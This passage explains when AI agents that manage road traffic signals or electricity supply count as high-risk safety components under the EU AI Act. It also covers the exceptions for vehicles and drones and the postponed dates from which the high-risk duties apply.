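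Whether a team of trained agents counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its use. Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. A system that sets speed limits to warn drivers of stopped traffic would probably qualify if it operated in the EU. It is less clear whether software that only adjusts signal timing to reduce delays would qualify, especially if a separate controller prevents conflicting green lights. However, the act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people, so software that could cause a queue to back up onto a motorway may qualify even if its purpose is to save time.

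Other systems can be high-risk if the AI is a safety component of a product that needs third-party certification under the EU product laws listed in the act. Road vehicles and civil drones are an exception, as their own sector laws apply and Article 15 does not bind them directly.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including road traffic and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.
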